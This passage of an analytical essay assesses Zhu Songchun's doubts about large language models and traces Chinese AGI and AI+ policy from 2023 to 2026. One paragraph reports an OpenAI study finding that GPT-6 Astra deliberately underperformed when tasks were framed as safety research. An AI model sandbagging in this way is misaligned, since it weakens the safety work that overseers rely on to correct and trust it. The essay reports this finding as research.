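Tian Wei of CGTN interviewed Zhu in August 2023 and again on 5 March 2026. In the 2026 interview, he said that most company people who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the term to raise money. In July he told Tencent Tech that language models are useful for conversation, writing and programming, but that their usefulness does not show that they lead to AGI. He now put more weight on "social intelligence", such as grasping unspoken intentions and responsibilities. His advice on talent had also widened. IT之家 reports that he said AI needs people trained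 across the humanities, science and engineering.

As Tencent Tech observed, Zhu's technical judgement had not changed in three years, although he now saw a bubble in American investment. In his July 2026 speech, he said the turmoil in technology shares had confirmed his earlier doubts about big data, big computing power and big models. Share prices are poor evidence for those doubts, because investors can lose money on a technology that works.

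### His doubts and the results of late 2026

Zhu's criticisms included the testable claim that large language models lack mathematical and causal reasoning. The mathematical part is no longer tenable. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus, and a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*).

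Another result comes closer to what Zhu means by general AI. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard set-up and, in a run that ARC Prize verified, 100 percent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

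Zhu could reply that he only ruled out reaching general AI by enlarging the models of his day, and that developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning and many tools. That would keep his claim true but make it much less useful as advice, because anyone who had followed it and treated language models as a dead end would have missed these results. Other Chinese sceptics made more cautious claims. Hannas and colleagues report that Tang Jie, who founded the model developer Zhipu, told audiences that scaling could still go much further but would not be enough without embodiment.

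Zhu's view is also strongest on embodiment. A proof checker shows at once whether a step is valid, and a game has fixed rules, but a kitchen has neither fixed rules nor an instant check on each step. The methods that succeed in mathematics may therefore not produce a machine that can look after a household. The agents in *TongSIM* struggled with household tasks, although they predate the strongest models of 2026.

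Zhu's point about data still holds, but more narrowly. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn a new environment from limited experience, but only after training on far more words than any child hears. Where recordings are scarce, as with many physical skills, a method that needs fewer of them would still be valuable. This is a reason to fund Zhu's research alongside language models, but only a weak reason to fund it instead of them.

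It is harder to judge whether current systems set their own goals. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, already browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, though on behalf of a user (Fortune, December 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*). Models also show signs of acting on something like values nobody deliberately gave them. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of graded items when researchers framed the work as safety research, against 16 percent when they framed it as capabilities research. OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts but could not find the exact cause.

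That finding supports Zhu's best remaining argument, which is that if capable machines will have values anyway, their designers should be able to read and adjust them. His explicit value functions are meant to allow this. Tong Tong's liking for tidiness is easy to inspect because a programmer set it. BIGAI has not yet shown that values would be as easy to inspect in an agent with abilities close to those of GPT-6 Astra.

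## What Chinese policy did from 2023 to 2026

### The other requests of March 2023

Zhu asked for more, and in vaguer terms, than the other people whose AI plans ChinaTalk translated in March 2023. Zhou Hongyi, Liu Qingfeng and Kou Gang all wanted help with large language models, and each proposed measures a ministry could introduce without first deciding that AI was as important as nuclear weapons.

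Zhou explained his plan for a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI" to Peng. He said that OpenAI had concentrated on research while Microsoft supplied the engineering and product sense, and that a Chinese pairing could use customer feedback to improve its models. He also asked the state to support several long-term open-source projects at the national level.

Liu is the president of iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice-recognition company, and was a delegate to the National People's Congress, not the CPPCC. He proposed a public computing platform where research institutes and start-ups could train models, and a national platform for pooling data. Kou wanted dedicated lines to join China's supercomputing and AI computing centres into one network. He said that demand rose and fell differently across regions and that provinces had no way to share capacity.

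By 2026 much of what Liu and Kou wanted was national policy. The Chinese text of the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 provides for nationwide monitoring and dispatch of computing power, cheaper computing for small companies, and collections of text and other data for training AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that the national network should send work to underused data centres, which is close to Kou's idea. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (August 2026), a vice-minister of industry said that China had more than 70 major computing corridors around its hubs by the end of June 2026. He put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a quintillion operations per second).

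The outcome of Zhou's requests is less clear. In its 2026 work report, the government promised to support open-source AI communities, but the best-known Chinese open models came from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, not from national projects like those he had proposed.

If the CPPCC registered Zhu's proposal, some government body had to send him a written reply. ChinaTalk's roundup came out too early to include one, and neither ChinaTalk's later debate on Chinese AGI policy nor the Jamestown Foundation's analysis mentions one. It is unclear which ministry handled the proposal and whether it promised him anything.

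### General AI enters official language

In late April 2023, less than two months after Zhu filed his proposal, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, called for developing general AI and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, China's top leaders had not used the term "general AI" before.

A couple of months later, an opinion article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, referred back to the meeting. It contrasted specialised AI with general AI, which it described as systems that can do many tasks and are still at an early stage. Party media often clarify leadership decisions in this way, so the article supports the milder reading of the Chinese term, although it doesn't show what each Politburo member had in mind.

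The industry ministry's response was modest. It made general AI a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. That grouping suggests the ministry did not think general AI was now as important as nuclear weapons. The general AI projects included computing centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

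Local governments went further. In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures with general AI in their title. According to Matthew Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation, the city would pool computing power from several cloud providers, open up training data, fund research on large models and build platforms for evaluating general AI. It would also explore "new paths" to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Of all these policies, this last one came closest to Zhu's views on method, though the city had been funding his institute since 2020.

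Anhui province, where iFlytek has its headquarters, adopted a three-year action plan for general AI covering 2023 to 2025. A related competition that December drew more than 300 teams, and the province offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up there. The effort was as much a way to attract companies as a research programme. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate says the details of the local plans mostly concern applications such as health care, government services and self-driving cars.

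At the March 2024 Two Sessions, Premier Li Qiang launched the AI+ policy to spread AI through the economy. Yu found in *Two Sessions on AI* that most delegates now regarded AGI as a distant goal and thought China's advantage lay in applications. Liu was an exception, and asked the state to pursue AGI through research on algorithms, computing and data. Zhang Yunquan, a CPPCC member at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still saw state mobilisation as something China needed to start, a year after Zhu's proposal. He asked for state-coordinated teams on the model of "two bombs, one satellite" to work on supercomputing and AI chips, and complained that competition among hundreds of Chinese models had scattered the country's computing power.

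Shanghai issued a notice on general AI in April 2025, with subfields that included robotics, AI for science and brain-inspired intelligence. That month, Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI. He told members to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and called for AI hardware and software under China's own control. Johnson considers this a tacit endorsement of AGI. But none of the passages he quotes contains the term, and Xi had already urged scientists to explore the frontiers of AI in 2018, more than four years before Zhu's proposal.

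### AI+ and the Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions that expanded the AI+ policy and set targets for adoption. New smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should reach more than 70 percent of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The opening section, which contains these targets, does not mention general AI, and a country could meet all of them with systems far short of AGI.

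The National People's Congress adopted the Five-Year Plan when its annual session closed on 12 March 2026, according to Janes. The plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, then calls on the country to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

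The new sentence on general AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan matters because it makes general AI a direction for development in the main plan for the whole economy. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, although the Chinese term appeared in the 2017 AI plan, from which Johnson quotes a line about mathematical models for "data-driven" general AI.

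The plan's wording suggests a firmer commitment to AI+ than to general AI. It calls for the country to "explore" paths to general AI but to "fully implement" AI+. It also calls only for studying whether to build very large AI computing clusters, which a serious attempt to reach AGI by enlarging language models would need.

AI as a whole did become more prominent. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of it in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, also writing in DigiChina's forum, calls AI "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". Zhu had wanted this prominence for general AI in particular.

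Some reports made the plan sound closer to his request than it is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) says China pledged "extraordinary measures" to support its bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In the Chinese text, the sentence about these measures lists chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next section, among frontier fields that receive "strategic deployments", although the list is open-ended and AI depends on chips and software. The plan does apply the word "extraordinary" directly to AI in a chapter on education, where it concerns new university courses.

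Later decisions continued to focus on applications. In October 2026 a State Council meeting called for innovation led by applications, and the industry ministry planned to bring AI development platforms to more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028 (ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026)). According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (December 2026), the government had by then set up more than 30 national bases for trying out AI in industry, and an official of the state planning commission named mining, work at heights and disaster response as priorities for new projects.

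### What Zhu's group received

Zhu's organisation, BIGAI, gained a key laboratory and a doctoral programme in 2023. The science ministry approved the laboratory, which works on "cross-media" general AI, meaning AI that combines vision, sound and language. The education ministry supports the doctoral programme, in which each student has one supervisor at a university and one at BIGAI.

According to BIGAI's brochure, the programme aims to overcome the limits of AI based on big data. The state was therefore helping to train researchers in Zhu's approach while most of its AI policy promoted the large models he criticised. Supporting both approaches is sensible when nobody knows which one leads to general AI, but it falls far short of giving Zhu's priority.

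The brochure uses "new national system", the state's term for national mobilisation, to describe how BIGAI works. Professors and their students do exploratory research at the universities, BIGAI builds the results into complete systems, and joint laboratories adapt them for leading companies. This resembles the chain from research to industry that Zhu wanted the central government to plan, but it covers only one institute and its partners. In 2025 the party leadership and the State Council named Zhu a national model worker for his contributions to AI.

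The timing of these awards, and of the policies on general AI, does not show that the proposal caused them. ChatGPT is an obvious common cause of the proposal and the policies. It had prompted several members to file AI proposals that March, and the Politburo would have had good reason to discuss the subject in April without Zhu. Much of the support also grew out of earlier work. BIGAI had been working with the science and education ministries since its founding, and it opened its special undergraduate classes at Peking and Tsinghua in 2021.

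Zhu had also told high-level state bodies about his project directly, so he could have influenced policy even if no minister read the proposal. Evidence for the proposal's own influence would be a ministry's reply accepting part of it, or an account by someone who drafted the later policies. Those policies contain little that only Zhu had asked for. Several of the 2023 requests sought support for computing, data and domestic technology. Only Zhu's asked for the rank of "two bombs, one satellite", which the policies do not grant.

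### Whether China has a general AI project

Johnson argued in October 2025 that AGI has become central to Chinese planning. He thinks the party is pursuing advanced research and wide use of AI together, and that each supports the other. In his account, applications bring growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China control of the technology. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. If he is right, the emphasis on applications in AI+ doesn't show that Beijing lacks interest in AGI.

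That last point is sound, since a government can do both, but Johnson's evidence that China is doing both is weaker. He treats official references to "general large models", AI agents and "new-generation AI" as references to AGI, although a ministry could want all three simply to modernise factories. The Five-Year Plan, published five months after his article, supports his argument by naming general AI explicitly, but general AI does not have the central place in the plan that he describes.

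ChinaTalk's debate between a Believer and a Skeptic ends in the Skeptic's favour. It concludes that Xi talks in general terms about mobilising the country as it did for the bomb, but has not applied the idea to AGI, and that there is no sign of an effort to pool resources for it. China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several of the largest clusters, but they were spread across many smaller centres that were often partly idle. The Believer attributes the lack of such clusters to American export controls rather than a lack of ambition. The controls limit the total supply, but they do not explain why the chips China had were so scattered.

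*The Believer*'s best evidence is a Bank of China programme, announced in January 2025, to provide one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for AI, robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. Direct state investment is much smaller. Miao Wei, a former industry minister now on the CPPCC's standing committee, put the national AI investment fund at 60.06 billion yuan in an article translated by Tracking People's Daily (*Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance*, 2026). He wanted companies to lead, with the concentrated national effort reserved for high-end chips and basic software.

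The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Johnson writes that the pursuit of AGI is "not a quixotic moonshot" but part of a wider system of planning, and ChinaTalk denies that there is a moonshot. China could have AGI among its long-term goals, as Johnson believes, without the dedicated programme that Zhu's comparison implied. Its decisions up to late 2026 fit that description best.

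ChinaTalk says it would reconsider if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically and changed their public tone. More specific signs would be a lead agency with its own budget for general AI, a target for what systems can do instead of how many people use them, or an order reserving the best chips for a few laboratories. The very large clusters that the Five-Year Plan proposes to study are the most useful thing to watch. Johnson's view will look much more plausible if the state builds them and gives them to one or two teams to train ever stronger models, but not if it rents them to thousands of companies as part of AI+.

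A state takeover of a leading laboratory would be even stronger evidence. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded in July 2026, Irene Zhang describes how the state could partly nationalise a company whose model proved exceptionally good at hacking. Three of her colleagues put the chance of this at 15 percent. A few days before the recording, Xi had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that he favoured open-source AI. The presenter, Jordan Schneider, said that Chinese policy documents treat AI as a "normal technology".

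A secret AGI programme is possible, and the weapons programme was also secret. Geopolitechs observes that Chinese officials say so little about AGI that foreigners guess there is a hidden Manhattan Project. Such guesses can do harm. The Center for Humane Technology recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when an American government report credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range missiles it did not have, and the United States built up its arsenal in response. A hidden AGI programme would also need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to conceal than a design office.

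### The gap Zhu feared

Zhu warned in 2023 that the gap between China and the United States in AI "may continue to widen". For publicly available language models, it has not widened steadily. According to Yu, Liu thought in March 2024 that iFlytek's model needed another six months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and that GPT-5 might widen the gap to more than a year. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk said in July 2026 that the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead in recent months, until the Chinese models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 were released. Schneider added that Kimi K3 was still worse at hacking than Mythos, a leading American model.

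Liu was guessing about his own company's product, and Zakaria and Schneider were giving first impressions of a model released that week, so their remarks do not measure how much China gained. The remarks also leave out anything American and Chinese laboratories had built but not released.

The spending gap that Zhu had cited to explain his concern did widen. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together made about $206 billion in capital investments in 2024, according to figures in ChinaTalk's debate. With Meta, they planned about $650 billion for 2026, whereas leading Chinese AI companies each spent around 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in 2025, according to Miao. Chinese companies still gained on the best American models in mid-2026 without the kind of national programme Zhu had requested. Their success weakens his claim that China needed to treat general AI like the bomb to keep up, though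 it isn't an argument against public support in general, because the state helped them with computing centres, power and trained engineers.

Zhu could answer that comparing language models is irrelevant, because he does not believe they lead to AGI. On that view, the success of Kimi K3 is weak evidence of who will build AGI first. The American spending he cited in 2023 would also be poor evidence that China was falling behind, because most of it went to a company building language models.
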